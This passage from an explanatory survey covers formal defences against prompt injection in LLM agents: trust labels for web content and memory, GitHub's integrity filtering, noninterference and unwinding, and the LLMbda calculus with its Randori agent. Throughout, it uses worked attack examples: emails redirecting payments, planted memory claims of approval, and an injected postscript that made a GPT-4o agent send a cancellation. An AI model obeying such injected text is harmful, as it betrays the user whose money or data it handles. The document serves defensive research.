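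### Who wrote a web page?

Browsers separate principals by website. Under the same-origin policy, a page from an attacker's site can't read or change a page from the user's bank, even if both are open at once (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026). An agent that reads both pages into one context removes that separation. Google's design for the agent in Chrome partly restores it. For each task, a separate gating function selects which sites the agent may read and which of those it may also act on, and the model receives no content from any other site.

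However, a rule based on sites treats everyone on a site as one principal. A forum page contains menus from the operator, $W$, and posts from many authors. The agent needs the menus to navigate the site, but anyone with an account could have posted an injection.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, try to separate the two. Their system, SA-CUA, uses screenshots to control a computer. They count a region of the screen as user-generated if anyone besides the site's operator could influence what appears there, even if the site's software wrote it. For example, the time of a post is user-generated because the poster chose when to post, but the word "created" beside it is not user-generated. The definition counts many harmless details as untrusted, but Seip and colleagues chose it because people and models can apply it consistently, without judging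 whether a detail is long enough to carry an attack. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* applies the same principle to tool calls. If a stranger's bug report led the model to pick a tool, the choice counts as the stranger's, even if the tool's name came from a trusted list.

SA-CUA starts with the page's whole content hidden from the planning model and reveals only the parts it has rules for trusting. A language model proposes the rules for each type of page from an outline in which every piece of text is replaced by its length, so the text can't argue for its own trustworthiness. A later check reads the text but can only delete rules. An earlier method by Nikolić and colleagues, untrusted content masking, works in the opposite direction and shows everything that no rule hides. It was designed for site owners to mark the untrusted regions, but in this comparison a language model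 proposed the rules for both methods. These are the error rates on 115 hand-labelled web screens:

| Model that proposed the rules | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Earlier masking | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Earlier masking | 36.7% | 4.7% |

The difference comes mostly from the default. If a rule is missing, SA-CUA hides a button it could have shown, while the earlier method shows a stranger's post. Across websites and desktop programs, SA-CUA left none of 6,467 untrusted pieces of free text visible. That is strong evidence, though a new site's layout could still defeat the rules. SA-CUA also hides from the planner more than half of what the site's operator put on the page.

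To recover some of this, SA-CUA has an optional shortcut that reveals text matching one of 24 short patterns, such as a price, a date or a reference number, on the grounds that it is too short to contain an instruction. The shortcut makes about 60% of the untrusted text of this kind on web pages visible. Limiting the text to these patterns protects reasonably well against hidden instructions, but it protects Alice less, because a false invoice needs only a believable price to deceive her.

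The division is still between the operator and everyone else. SA-CUA lets users list trusted email contacts as well as trusted sites, but its labels don't distinguish Alice's supplier from an anonymous poster on the same page.

### Who owns the model's output?

Under Myers and Liskov's rule for functions, the model provider is a writer of everything the model produces. Every principal who wants the agent to do anything must therefore accept $M$, which is hardly a free choice when there are so few providers. A strict reading would also count everyone who wrote the model's training data, including much of the public web, because they affected its output too. Labelling the model with $M$ alone means that someone vouches for the provider's handling of all that text, as a principal does when endorsing data.

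Agent designers mostly avoid the question by giving the model no label of its own. In SPA, Girrens and Wang label a quarantined model's output with the combined labels of its inputs and of the decision to run it, so the label doesn't record the model's own contribution. *Kairos (2026)* describes a monitor that has no access to the agent's internals. It labels incoming events by source, then has to derive labels again when the agent tries to act, because values have passed through the model in between.

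Alice and the developer both contributed to the reply, so under the decentralized model they own it jointly, and neither can relax the policies on it enough to release it without the other. This applies even to a sentence that came entirely from one of them, because nobody can yet show that it did.

### Systems with more than two levels

GitHub has put an ordered set of levels into use. Its Agentic Workflows run coding agents on software projects, and a gateway removes items below a chosen level before the model sees them. These are the levels, as GitHub documents them:

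| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private projects |
| Unapproved | Content from people who have contributed before or are contributing to the project for the first time |
| None | Content from everyone else, including people new to GitHub |
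| Blocked | Content from users the project has banned, which the agent never sees |

Public projects require "approved" by default. In the GitHub attack described earlier, that setting would have removed the stranger's bug report before the agent read it. It would also have stopped the agent from fixing the bug until a maintainer endorsed the report with a label or a thumbs-up. A reaction counts only if the account that left it has reached a set level, which guards against the sort of problem Arden and colleagues identified.

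GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system based on decentralized information flow control. Each item carries a set of tags, such as one for "approved" in a particular project. A GitHub-specific component assigns the tags, and a simple monitor compares the sets without interpreting them, so other data sources can be added without changing the monitor. Within a project, though, only the maintainers' view of what to trust counts, and an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets "approved" for anything they post. The system also tracks where private data goes but does not yet prevent leaks.

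Some research designs divide trust using more than two labels. *APPA* gives each session a list of permitted readers and a trust level, and combining two sources keeps only the readers they share and the lower trust level. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow (2026)* protects one person's private data. That person lists who may always receive it and who never may, and a program checks the content of messages to anyone else. Neither design's labels record which owner imposed which restriction.

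SAFE-Mem, a memory system from Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, comes closer to Myers and Liskov's idea. It sorts stored statements by how much they would bind the agent, from a mere description, through attributes, preferences and rules, up to a permission. Each statement also has an authority, the strongest of these that its source may establish. The user's own messages can establish a permission, while an email can establish only a description, whatever it says about its author. The statement then counts as the lower of the two:

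$$\lambda(c) = \min(\kappa(c), \alpha(c)),$$

where $\kappa$ is the kind of statement and $\alpha$ its authority. If an email says "Alice has approved automatic payments to us", the assistant may later report that the email said so, but may not treat it as approval. The harness also refuses a tool call if an account number in it came only from such a description.

In SAFE-Mem, each principal has authority only over itself. If Alice and the bookkeeping company shared an assistant, Alice's statements could set her own preferences but not the company's refund policy. In tests with GPT-5.6-terra, planted memories affected 26.7% of answers without a defence and 2.6% with SAFE-Mem. A stricter defence, TMA-NM, reduced the figure to 2.7%, but the agent then recalled only 9.6% of what users had asked it to remember, compared with 86.3% with SAFE-Mem.

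A language model still decides what kind of statement each request needs. It reads only the request, so an email can't influence that decision, but the model can make mistakes. If it wrongly decides that a question about Alice's approved suppliers needs only a description, the email's claim can be accepted as an answer.

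## What does noninterference require?

Noninterference addresses whether an email changed what the assistant did, which labels and monitors don't establish. It does this by comparing what a system does in different circumstances. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does ever changes what the second group sees.

Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) to separate a security policy, which specifies what must not affect what, from the machine that is supposed to satisfy it. Biba's rules describe a mechanism, because they specify which reads and writes a system must refuse. A noninterference policy specifies only the result and lets designers choose how to achieve it.

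### Purging a sequence of commands

Goguen and Meseguer model a system as a deterministic state machine with sets of users, states and commands. One function gives the next state when a user issues a command, and another gives the output that each user sees in each state. Because the machine is deterministic, the sequence of commands so far determines what each user sees.

Let $w$ be such a sequence, with a record of who issued each command, and let $w_u$ be what user $u$ sees after it. For a group of users $G$, the purged sequence $P_G(w)$ is what remains of $w$ after deleting every command from $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

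$$[[w]]_u = [[P_G(w)]]_u \quad \text{for every sequence } w \text{ and every } u \in G'.$$

The main application was confidentiality. If $G$ contains the users with access to secrets, and deleting their commands never changes what the other users see, then the others can't learn the secrets from the machine.

The condition can also apply to a set of commands instead of a group of users, and an example from Goguen and Meseguer shows how strict it is. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file don't interfere with a user, and the file didn't exist at the start, the machine must always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone has created it.

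### A machine with four states

Suppose Alice has one command, *pay*, which pays her rent to an account number she supplied earlier. A stranger has one command, *send*, which delivers an email to Alice's assistant. The bank issues no commands and sees only the payment, if there is one. The policy forbids the stranger from interfering with the bank.

Here are two versions of the machine, which differ in a single entry. Both start in the state "empty".

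| State | What the bank sees | Next state after *send* | Next state after *pay* (safe version) | Next state after *pay* (unsafe version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | Mail | Paid | Paid |
| Mail | Nothing | Mail | Paid | Stolen |
| Paid | Rent goes to the landlord | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Stolen | Rent goes to the stranger | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |

In the unsafe version, the sequence *send, pay* sends the rent to the stranger. Purging the stranger's command leaves only *pay*, which sends the rent to the landlord. The bank sees a different payment in each case, so the machine violates noninterference.

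In the safe version, the bank sees the rent go to the landlord after any sequence that contains *pay*, and sees nothing after any other sequence. Deleting *send* commands never changes what the bank sees, so the machine satisfies noninterference. The argument is easy because the machine is small, but it still has to cover infinitely many sequences.

### Unwinding

Goguen and Meseguer (1984), in *Unwinding and Inference Control*, introduced a way to avoid reasoning about whole sequences. Their unwinding theorem replaces the claim about all runs with checks on single steps. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out these checks in detail. First, sort the machine's states into groups that are meant to look alike to a given observer, and write $s \sim t$ if $s$ and $t$ are in the same group. Then check three conditions:

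1. **Output consistency:** if $s \sim t$, the observer sees the same thing in both states.
2. **Local respect:** a command from someone who must not interfere with the observer never moves the machine to a different group.
3. **Step consistency:** if $s \sim t$ and the same command runs in both states, the two resulting states are also in the same group.

Comparing two runs of the machine shows why these conditions are enough. One run executes the full sequence, the other executes the purged one, and both start in the same state. If the purge deletes the next command, only the first run executes it, and local respect keeps that run in its group. Otherwise, both runs execute the command, and step consistency keeps them in the same group as each other. Output consistency then guarantees that the observer sees the same thing at the end of both runs.

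For the safe machine, all three checks succeed if "empty" and "mail" share a group and "paid" and "stolen" each have their own. For the unsafe machine, no grouping passes all three. Local respect requires "empty" and "mail" to share a group, because *send* leads from one to the other. Step consistency then requires "paid" and "stolen" to share a group, because *pay* leads to them from "empty" and "mail". But the bank sees different payments in those two states, so output consistency fails. Rushby proved that every machine that satisfies noninterference has some grouping that passes, so the unsafe machine violates noninterference.

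Unwinding can also show why Biba's rules protect an agent. Suppose the harness keeps Alice's requests in one context and the stranger's email in another, never copies anything from the second context into the first, and refuses every payment the model proposes in the second. The email's arrival and everything the model does in the second context count as the stranger's commands. Two states look alike to the bank if they differ only in the contents of the second context.

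Local respect holds because the stranger's commands change nothing outside that context. Step consistency holds because the model's actions in the first context depend only on what that context contains. (This assumes that the model always produces the same output from the same context. Developers don't usually run language models that way, so a realistic version needs probabilities.) Output consistency holds because both states include the same past payments.

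The proof assumes only that the model is deterministic. If the harness put everything in one context and had no monitor, step consistency would require the model to propose the same payment after every possible email, and nobody knows how to prove that about a language model. The proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) also don't rely on the model's behaviour. Dongol uses unwinding and related methods to check small agents against a weaker condition, and lets the attacker choose which texts the model obeys and when.

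### The two-run form

For prompt injection, the group to purge is the sources of untrusted text, and the outputs are consequential actions. Let $t$ stand for the trusted inputs, such as the developer's instructions and Alice's request, and $u$ for the untrusted text. Let $A(t,u)$ be the consequential actions that the agent then takes, with their arguments. Noninterference requires

$$A(t,u) = A(t,u') \quad \text{for all } t, u \text{ and } u'.$$

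Noninterference requires an agent to take the same actions in any two runs with the same trusted inputs, even if the untrusted texts differ. An agent is therefore susceptible to injection if, for some trusted input $t$, there are untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$ for which its actions differ, so that $A(t,u) \neq A(t,u')$.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) defines security for agents in a similar way. It keeps the trusted instruction fixed, changes the untrusted text, and checks whether this affects some protected fact about the output, such as whether the agent selects a forbidden tool. The definition is more lenient because it compares only untrusted texts that match in whatever the policy allows the agent to use. Judgment integrity, as Qu and colleagues define it, is more lenient for a similar reason: it covers only task-irrelevant insertions.

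The order of events matters too. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, gives the example of an agent that pays Bob £100 for an invoice and then reads the word "cancel" from its user. Suppose that in a second run, an attacker's text delays the payment until after the cancellation. Both runs have the same trusted inputs and the same list of payments, but in the second the agent pays after the user told it not to. Dongol therefore records each run's trusted inputs and actions together, in the order they happened, and compares these records.

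### Why one transcript is not enough

Many security rules apply to one run of a system at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The paper calls this kind of rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one run. A system satisfies the rule if each of its traces does, so a single trace with a file read followed by a network write proves that the system broke it.

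Under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such conditions hyperproperties. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its traces.

Suppose a transcript shows Alice's assistant paying an attacker called Mallory. This doesn't prove that the assistant is susceptible to injection, because it might have paid Mallory whatever the email said. Dongol describes an agent that pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of the invoice, and classifies this as a bug rather than a vulnerability. A transcript of a correct payment doesn't prove that the assistant is safe either, because another email might have redirected the money. Two transcripts with the same trusted inputs and different payments are enough to prove that the assistant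 is susceptible, but proving from transcripts that it isn't would require covering every possible email.

Clarkson and Schneider show that if two finite runs are always enough to prove a violation, a tester can turn the condition into an ordinary trace property of a larger system, made of two copies of the original running side by side. For an agent, the tester would give both copies the same request but different emails, and require their actions to match. Standard verification methods apply because this rule is about a single run of the combined system.

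AgentDojo's security checks mostly examine single runs. Alpay and Alpay instead pair each hostile document with a harmless control, run under the same task and policy, and subtract the violation rate in the controls. They detect violations by looking for an exact marker, such as a secret string or the name of a forbidden action, so a model that paraphrased the secret would escape detection. They acknowledge that a clean result doesn't certify noninterference.

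Similarly, a monitor observes only the current run, so it can't check what the agent would have done with a different email. Instead, it enforces a stricter rule on each run, such as "no payment from an untrusted context", chosen so that any system that obeys it also satisfies noninterference. Because the rule is stricter than noninterference, the monitor that Birgisson and colleagues described also stops some harmless programs.

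### Testing the invoice agent

When Alice asks an assistant with no monitor to pay an invoice, it might open any of the four emails. If it does what the email leads it to do, it pays $500 to the supplier, $500 to the supplier with reference 1147, some amount to the attacker for work nobody did, or $500 to someone else. These payments all differ, so any two of the emails show that the assistant is susceptible.

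The definition doesn't identify which email in a pair is the attack. For example, neither email is an attack when the pair is the genuine invoice and the one that asks for a reference number. Even an assistant that always did what Alice wanted would be susceptible, because she wants it to pay genuine invoices but not false ones. "Susceptible" therefore means only that untrusted text can affect consequential actions.

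A monitor that requires trusted arguments satisfies noninterference here, because it refuses the payment for all four emails. A Clark–Wilson pay procedure fails, because it pays the genuine invoice and rejects the false one. Even a filter that detected every malicious email would fail. The assistant would pay after a normal invoice but not after one the filter rejected, so a stranger could still affect whether it paid.

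Whether an agent satisfies noninterference also depends on which outputs count, so a claim that it does means little unless it specifies them. If the program that CaMeL writes in advance never branches on what the email contains, it calls the same sequence of tools for every email, and the agent satisfies noninterference for that sequence. The agent violates noninterference if the amount and the account number also count as outputs.

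### Deleting an email and replacing it

Goguen and Meseguer's original test deletes the stranger's command, while the two-run form replaces one text with another. An agent that passes the deletion test for every email also passes the replacement test, because its actions after either email match its actions after no email. However, an agent that passes the replacement test can still fail the deletion test.

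Suppose Alice's assistant follows the low-water-mark policy, and she asks it to check her inbox and then pay her rent. If there is an email from a stranger, opening it taints the context, and the monitor refuses the payment regardless of the email's content. Replacing the email with a different one doesn't change the outcome, so the assistant passes the replacement test. But it fails the deletion test, because without the email the context stays trusted and the payment goes through. A stranger can therefore block Alice's rent payment by sending her any email.

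In this example the influence passes through the label, not through anything the model writes. Rushby describes a similar weakness in the Bell–La Padula model, a set of access rules for military secrets. Bell–La Padula controlled information flow through files and other objects but not through the tables that recorded who could access them, which allowed some leaks. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* treats the two kinds of influence as separate conditions. There, noninterference concerns whether anyone can detect that an action took place, and "nonleakage" concerns the flow of data while the system runs.

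Inputs are also hard to delete cleanly when the system is a language model. In a state machine, deleting a command means that the corresponding step never happens. But Alice has told her assistant to read the email, so the harness still runs the mail tool and has to put some result in the context. That result might be an empty string or the words "no messages found", and the model will respond to it as to any other text, perhaps by searching another folder or asking Alice what she meant.

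If the email containing an invoice is deleted, any assistant asked to pay that invoice will behave differently, so the change is weak evidence that the email contained an attack. Replacing the email with one that differs only in the suspicious sentence is more informative, because the assistant can do the task in both runs. But the result depends on the replacement, and even if two emails lead to the same payment, a third might not.

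### Influence through a named intermediary

Alice wants the email to be able to influence her payments, but only through a check, such as the Clark–Wilson pay procedure. Under this policy, the stranger may affect the checker and the checker may affect the bank, but the stranger may not affect the bank directly. Such a policy is intransitive, because permission to affect the checker doesn't include permission to directly affect whatever the checker may affect.

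Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the header, which the network needs to read, goes through a separate bypass. Nothing else may pass from the private side to the network. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition can't express policies like this, though they had hoped it could. Purging deletes everything the private side does, so the network would have to receive the same thing whether or not anyone sent a message. For the same reason, the ordinary definition forbids Alice's email from affecting a payment even after a check.

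Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the solution, which is to purge fewer actions. An action by the stranger stays in the sequence if the checker acts later and is deleted otherwise. In general, the purge goes through the sequence backwards, starting with a set that contains only the observer. If whoever took an action may directly affect someone already in the set, the action stays and whoever took it joins the set. Otherwise, the action is deleted. The system is secure if the observer sees the same thing after the purged sequence as after the full one.

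Here is what remains of some short sequences when the observer is the bank:

| Sequence | After the ordinary purge | After the intransitive purge |
|---|---|---|
| Email, check | Check | Email, check |
| Check, email | Check | Check |
| Email 1, check, email 2 | Check | Email 1, check |

In the last row, the first email may affect the payment but the second may not, because nobody checked anything after it arrived.

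Only one of the three unwinding conditions has to change. Under ordinary step consistency, what an observer sees after a command may depend only on what the observer could see before it. Rushby's weaker version lets it also depend on what the command's issuer could see. Rushby illustrates this with a machine that has three registers, $u$, $v$ and $x$, all starting at zero. One user sets $u$ to 1 and another sets $v$ to 2. An intermediary sets $x$ to $u + v$, and a fourth user reads $x$. The machine is secure because the fourth user learns about $u$ and $v$ only when the intermediary acts. If reading returned $u + v$ directly, the fourth user would see a change before the intermediary acted, and the machine would be insecure.

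Several of the defences described earlier use a checker in this way. The checker can be a Clark–Wilson procedure, Alice herself when she approves a payment, or a program that reduces a quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no". Checking the condition also reveals some real mistakes. Jing's early system, for example, let an agent change a file after getting approval for it. The intransitive purge would delete that change because it came after the approval, yet the change affected what happened.

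The condition limits only the route that influence takes. A checker that approved everything would satisfy it, and so would a language model that copied an attacker's account number into the payment. After a check, the condition allows any part of the earlier email to affect the result, even if the checker examined only the order number.

In an example from Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, an agent reads an email and sends a reply after Alice approves it. Her approval lets the next outgoing message through, whatever it contains. The email tells the model to send Alice's private data, and the model does so after she approves the reply but before the agent sends it. Intransitive noninterference allows the email to affect this message because the email came before the approval. In a second version, Alice's approval covers the exact text of the reply, and the monitor blocks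 any other message. Rushby regards such requirements on an intermediary's behavior as a separate problem from specifying the channels.

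## Does a model's randomness break noninterference?

Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference for deterministic machines, so their definition can't apply to agents whose language models run with some randomness, as they usually do. In the early 1990s, researchers extended noninterference to random systems by comparing the probabilities of outputs instead of the outputs themselves. In 2026, other researchers proved that a harness can satisfy a slightly weaker version of this condition whatever model it runs.

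### Why outputs differ anyway

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a program called a decoder may then draw the next token at random. One different token can lead to a different tool call and so change what the agent does afterwards.

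Suppose Alice asks her assistant to pay her rent by Friday and lets it choose the day. It pays on Thursday in 70% of runs and on Friday in 30%. Her mailbox contains a stranger's email, but the harness keeps it in a separate context where it can't affect the payment. Two runs will still choose different days with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$, even if the email is the same in both. The requirement that $A(t,u) = A(t,u')$ therefore fails although the email has no influence. So two transcripts with different payments don't show that the email influenced the assistant, as they would if the assistant were deterministic.

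One way to relax the requirement is to compare the sets of possible outputs. *Probabilistic noninterference in a concurrent language* (Volpano and Smith, 1999) shows that this is too weak, using a program with a secret variable $x$ and a public variable $y$. Two threads run at once, and a coin flip decides which takes the next step. The first thread tests $x$, takes two extra steps if $x$ is 1, and then sets $y$ to 1. The second takes one step and then sets $y$ to 0. The final value of $y$ depends on which thread finishes last.

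Either value of $y$ is possible whatever $x$ is, so comparing the sets of possible outputs reveals no problem. But if $x$ is 0, both threads need two steps, and $y$ ends as 1 with probability 1/2. If $x$ is 1, the first thread needs four steps and usually finishes last, so $y$ ends as 1 with probability 13/16. Anyone who sees $y$ therefore learns something about $x$.

Comparing possibilities would be even less useful for language models. A decoder that draws from the model's full distribution gives every token some probability, so almost any payment is possible after any email, and almost any agent would pass. (Some decoders exclude the least likely tokens.)

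### Comparing probabilities

Gray (1992) developed a definition from 1991 that adapts Goguen and Meseguer's condition to systems that make random choices. Gray and Syverson (1998), in *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems*, restate it: nothing the users with secrets do may change the probability of any event that the other users can see. For an agent, the condition becomes

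$$\Pr[A(t,u) = a] = \Pr[A(t,u') = a] \quad \text{for all } t, u, u' \text{ and } a,$$

where $a$ is any sequence of consequential actions. This is probabilistic noninterference.

Here is how it applies to Alice's rent:

| Where the harness puts the email | What the email contains | Pays on Thursday | Pays on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate context | Anything | 70% | 30% |
| The same context as Alice's request | A newsletter | 70% | 30% |
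| The same context as Alice's request | A claim that Friday payments are safer | 40% | 60% |

The agent satisfies the condition with a separate context, because the probabilities are then the same for every email. It violates the condition with a shared context, even though both days are still possible after either email. The difference is usually measured by the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$, so replacing the newsletter with the other email changes the probability of each day by 30 percentage points.

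The definition doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each email is. In the model Gray and Syverson use, an adversary chooses everything that has no natural probability before the run starts, and everything after that is random. The stranger's email is one of those choices, and the condition must hold whatever the adversary chooses.

Randomness makes an agent harder to test, because a tester has to run it many times with each email. A hundred runs per email would probably reveal a shift in an action's probability from 70% to 40%. Reliably detecting a shift from 70% to 69% would take tens of thousands of runs per email, and no number of runs could show that the probabilities are exactly equal.

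### Fixing the random numbers

Another approach is to remove the randomness. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model's output is a deterministic function of its inputs once the state of the random number generator is fixed, along with the model, the context, the decoder and the numerical environment. If $r$ stands for all the random numbers in a run, we can write the agent's actions as $A(t,u,r)$ and require

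$$A(t,u,r) = A(t,u',r) \quad \text{for all } t, u, u' \text{ and } r.$$

An agent that satisfies this also satisfies probabilistic noninterference, provided that the email doesn't affect which $r$ the generator produces. The converse is false. Suppose the assistant chooses the day with a fair coin, and one email makes heads mean Thursday while another makes heads mean Friday. Each day has a 50% probability after either email, but the same flip leads to different days under the two emails.

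This stricter condition can also fail merely because the privileged and quarantined models draw from one stream of random numbers. A longer email may cause the quarantined model to use more of them. The privileged model then gets different numbers and may choose a different day, although its probabilities haven't changed.

A third approach treats the model as an oracle, a table that gives a reply for each step of a run and each possible conversation. The agent is deterministic once the table is fixed, and drawing the table's entries at random restores the probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) illustrates this with a program that asks a model twice to flip a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, and then counts the heads. If the table gives heads and then tails, the count is always one. Across randomly drawn tables, the count is zero 49% of the time, one 42%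 of the time and two 9% of the time, exactly as if the model had generated each reply when the program asked for it. Garby and colleagues proved this equivalence for every program in their language.

In practice, fixing the seed of the random number generator often doesn't make a model's outputs repeatable. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and *CoRun* (2026) reports that the same prompt with the same seed can produce different tokens when the shape of the batch changes. Software that prevents this exists, but it slows the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this may be why people mostly use it for debugging and verification. Probabilistic noninterference is more practical because it doesn't require repeatable outputs.

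Dongol avoids probabilities altogether by assuming that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys injected text.

### A language for conversations

LLMbda is a small programming language for writing harnesses, based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program is a function. Its values have labels, and so does the current conversation, which is the context the model reads. The February 2026 version of the paper assumed that a model always gives the same reply to the same conversation, as Costa and colleagues assume for FIDES. The July version allows random replies with any probability distribution.

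Four operations control the conversation:

| Operation | What it does | What happens to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Send | Adds a message to the conversation | The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the message's label |
| Receive | Gets a reply from the model, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code | The reply, and everything it computes, gets at least the conversation's label |
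| Fork | Runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then discards the copy | The original conversation keeps its label, and the result keeps the label it acquired |
| Clear | Empties the conversation | The conversation's label drops to that of the data that led the program to this step |

A reply takes the label of the whole conversation, as in Costa and colleagues' basic agent. A program can create a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy, and sending the email to the copy. When the fork ends, the original conversation continues, and it has never contained the email. The quarantined model's answer remains untrusted.

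When replies run as code, an attacker who controls the email may control the code. But code from an untrusted conversation starts with the untrusted label, and so does everything it computes. The proof therefore makes no assumption about what an attacker can get the model to write, or about the parser that converts the reply into code.

The language also has to control implicit flows. Suppose a program sends "pay today" to the trusted conversation only if the stranger's email contains the word "urgent". If the word is missing, the program sends nothing and the conversation stays trusted, yet the email still determined what the conversation contains. LLMbda tracks the label of the data that determined the program's current branch. If that label is untrusted, trying to send to a trusted conversation stops the run.

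An email can therefore still affect whether a run finishes, which conveys at most one bit of information. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter lacks the check, so a program can leak one bit after another.

A payment tool in LLMbda can also assert that an argument is trusted. If it isn't, the run stops before the payment.

### Runs that do not finish

Some runs never produce a result, because they loop forever or a check stops them. The probabilities of the possible results may then add up to less than 1. Garby and colleagues call this set of probabilities a subdistribution, and the difference from 1 is the probability that a run produces no result.

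Here are the results for Alice's rent after three different emails:

| | Pays on Thursday | Pays on Friday | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Email 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Email 3 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

Compared with email 1, email 2 stops some runs but doesn't make either payment more likely. Email 3 makes the Friday payment more likely. The theorem has to permit the first kind of difference and rule out the second, and it does so with a condition called compatibility. Two subdistributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ are compatible if there is a third, $\omega$, that gives every result at least as much probability as either of them:

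$$\mu(a) \le \omega(a) \quad \text{and} \quad \nu(a) \le \omega(a) \quad \text{for every } a, \qquad \text{with } \sum_a \omega(a) \le 1.$$

Emails 1 and 2 are compatible, because $\omega$ can be 70% for Thursday and 30% for Friday. Emails 1 and 3 are incompatible, because $\omega$ would have to be at least 70% for Thursday and at least 60% for Friday, which adds up to 130%.

Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, comparing only finished runs, but found it was wrong. With email 2, 75% of the finished runs pay on Thursday (60% out of 80%), compared with 70% for email 1. The simpler definition would therefore count email 2 as changing the choice of day, when it had only stopped some runs.

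By their main theorem, if the same program runs from two starting states that differ only in untrusted data, the subdistributions of its trusted results are compatible. They call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, because it allows untrusted data to affect whether a run finishes. If every run finishes, compatible distributions must be identical, so the trusted results satisfy the stricter condition of equal probabilities. If the model is deterministic, the theorem reduces to the usual one for deterministic programs, which is that two such runs have the same trusted results if both finish.

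The theorem also limits how much untrusted data can affect the results by stopping runs. If $\Delta$ is the statistical distance and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability of not finishing, then

$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) \le \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}.$$

For emails 1 and 2, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$ and the bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 0.2) = 0.1$, so the distance is as large as the theorem allows. If at least 99% of runs finish regardless of what the email contains, the distance is at most 0.01.

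The bound applies to a single run, so an email can have more influence if stopped runs are restarted. Suppose an email stops every run that would have paid the rent on Friday, and a program outside LLMbda keeps restarting the agent until a run finishes. The agent then always pays on Thursday, so the email has determined the day. To prevent this, retries have to take place inside the language, where the labels also apply to them.

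### How the proof works

Proving that two subdistributions are compatible requires finding a suitable $\omega$. Garby and colleagues find it by defining a second, imaginary way to run the program. This works like the normal way until the label of a computation becomes untrusted, then skips that computation and substitutes an empty value.

They prove three facts about this skipping version:

1. It gives each trusted result at least as much probability as the normal version does. The skipped computations couldn't have changed a trusted result, but they might have stopped the run.
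2. It gives the same probabilities whichever email is present, because it never uses the email. The model still replies at random in the trusted conversation, but that conversation is the same in both cases.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the normal subdistributions for two emails, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ the skipping ones. Then

$$\mu_1 \le \omega_1 = \omega_2 \ge \mu_2,$$

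so the skipping version provides the $\omega$ that compatibility requires.

The proof extends stripping, a technique described in Alpízar's *Secure Information Flow via Stripping and Fast Simulation* (2011). Smith and Alpízar removed the sensitive parts from a program's text before running it. That wouldn't work for an agent, because the model writes some of the code during the run and nobody knows all the labels in advance. Garby and colleagues instead had to define how to skip the sensitive parts as the program runs, which took 76 rules. They verified the whole proof with Lean, a proof checker.

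### A theorem about the harness

The theorem's only assumption about the model is that the probabilities of each reply depend only on the conversation so far. It holds even for a model that obeys every instruction it reads, so it is a theorem about the harness and doesn't imply that the model resists prompt injection.

Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that reads an email about a meeting and sends a reminder. In a postscript to the email, they asked for a cancellation note instead, and the agent, which used GPT-4o, sent one. This result is consistent with the theorem, because LLMbda had labelled the outgoing message untrusted. The injection succeeded because the agent's email tool didn't check the label.

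In a second version, the model wrote a program before it could see the email, and the email tool required a trusted subject and body. The agent then sent the reminder despite the postscript. The recipient's address was still untrusted, because a quarantined model had extracted it from the email. The theorem guarantees that the email couldn't change the subject or body, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the recipient.

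As with other label-based defences, the guarantee depends on correct labels and on checks in every tool that needs them. It does not cover integrity if a program uses LLMbda's "endorse" operation.

### Randori

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda to test whether an agent can still be useful under such strict rules. Like CaMeL, it has a privileged model that writes a program for the user's task before reading any untrusted data.

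These programs often contain mistakes, so the model needs several attempts. If an attempt fails on real data, the error message may contain text from an attacker, and showing it to the model would taint the next attempt. CaMeL censors parts of the error messages and starts each attempt as trusted, but this comes with no formal guarantee. Randori instead lets the model practise on invented data. Payments have no effect during practice, and every file contains the same placeholder sentence. Once a program works, the model writes a final version, which runs on the real account. (The name is a martial arts term for free sparring.)

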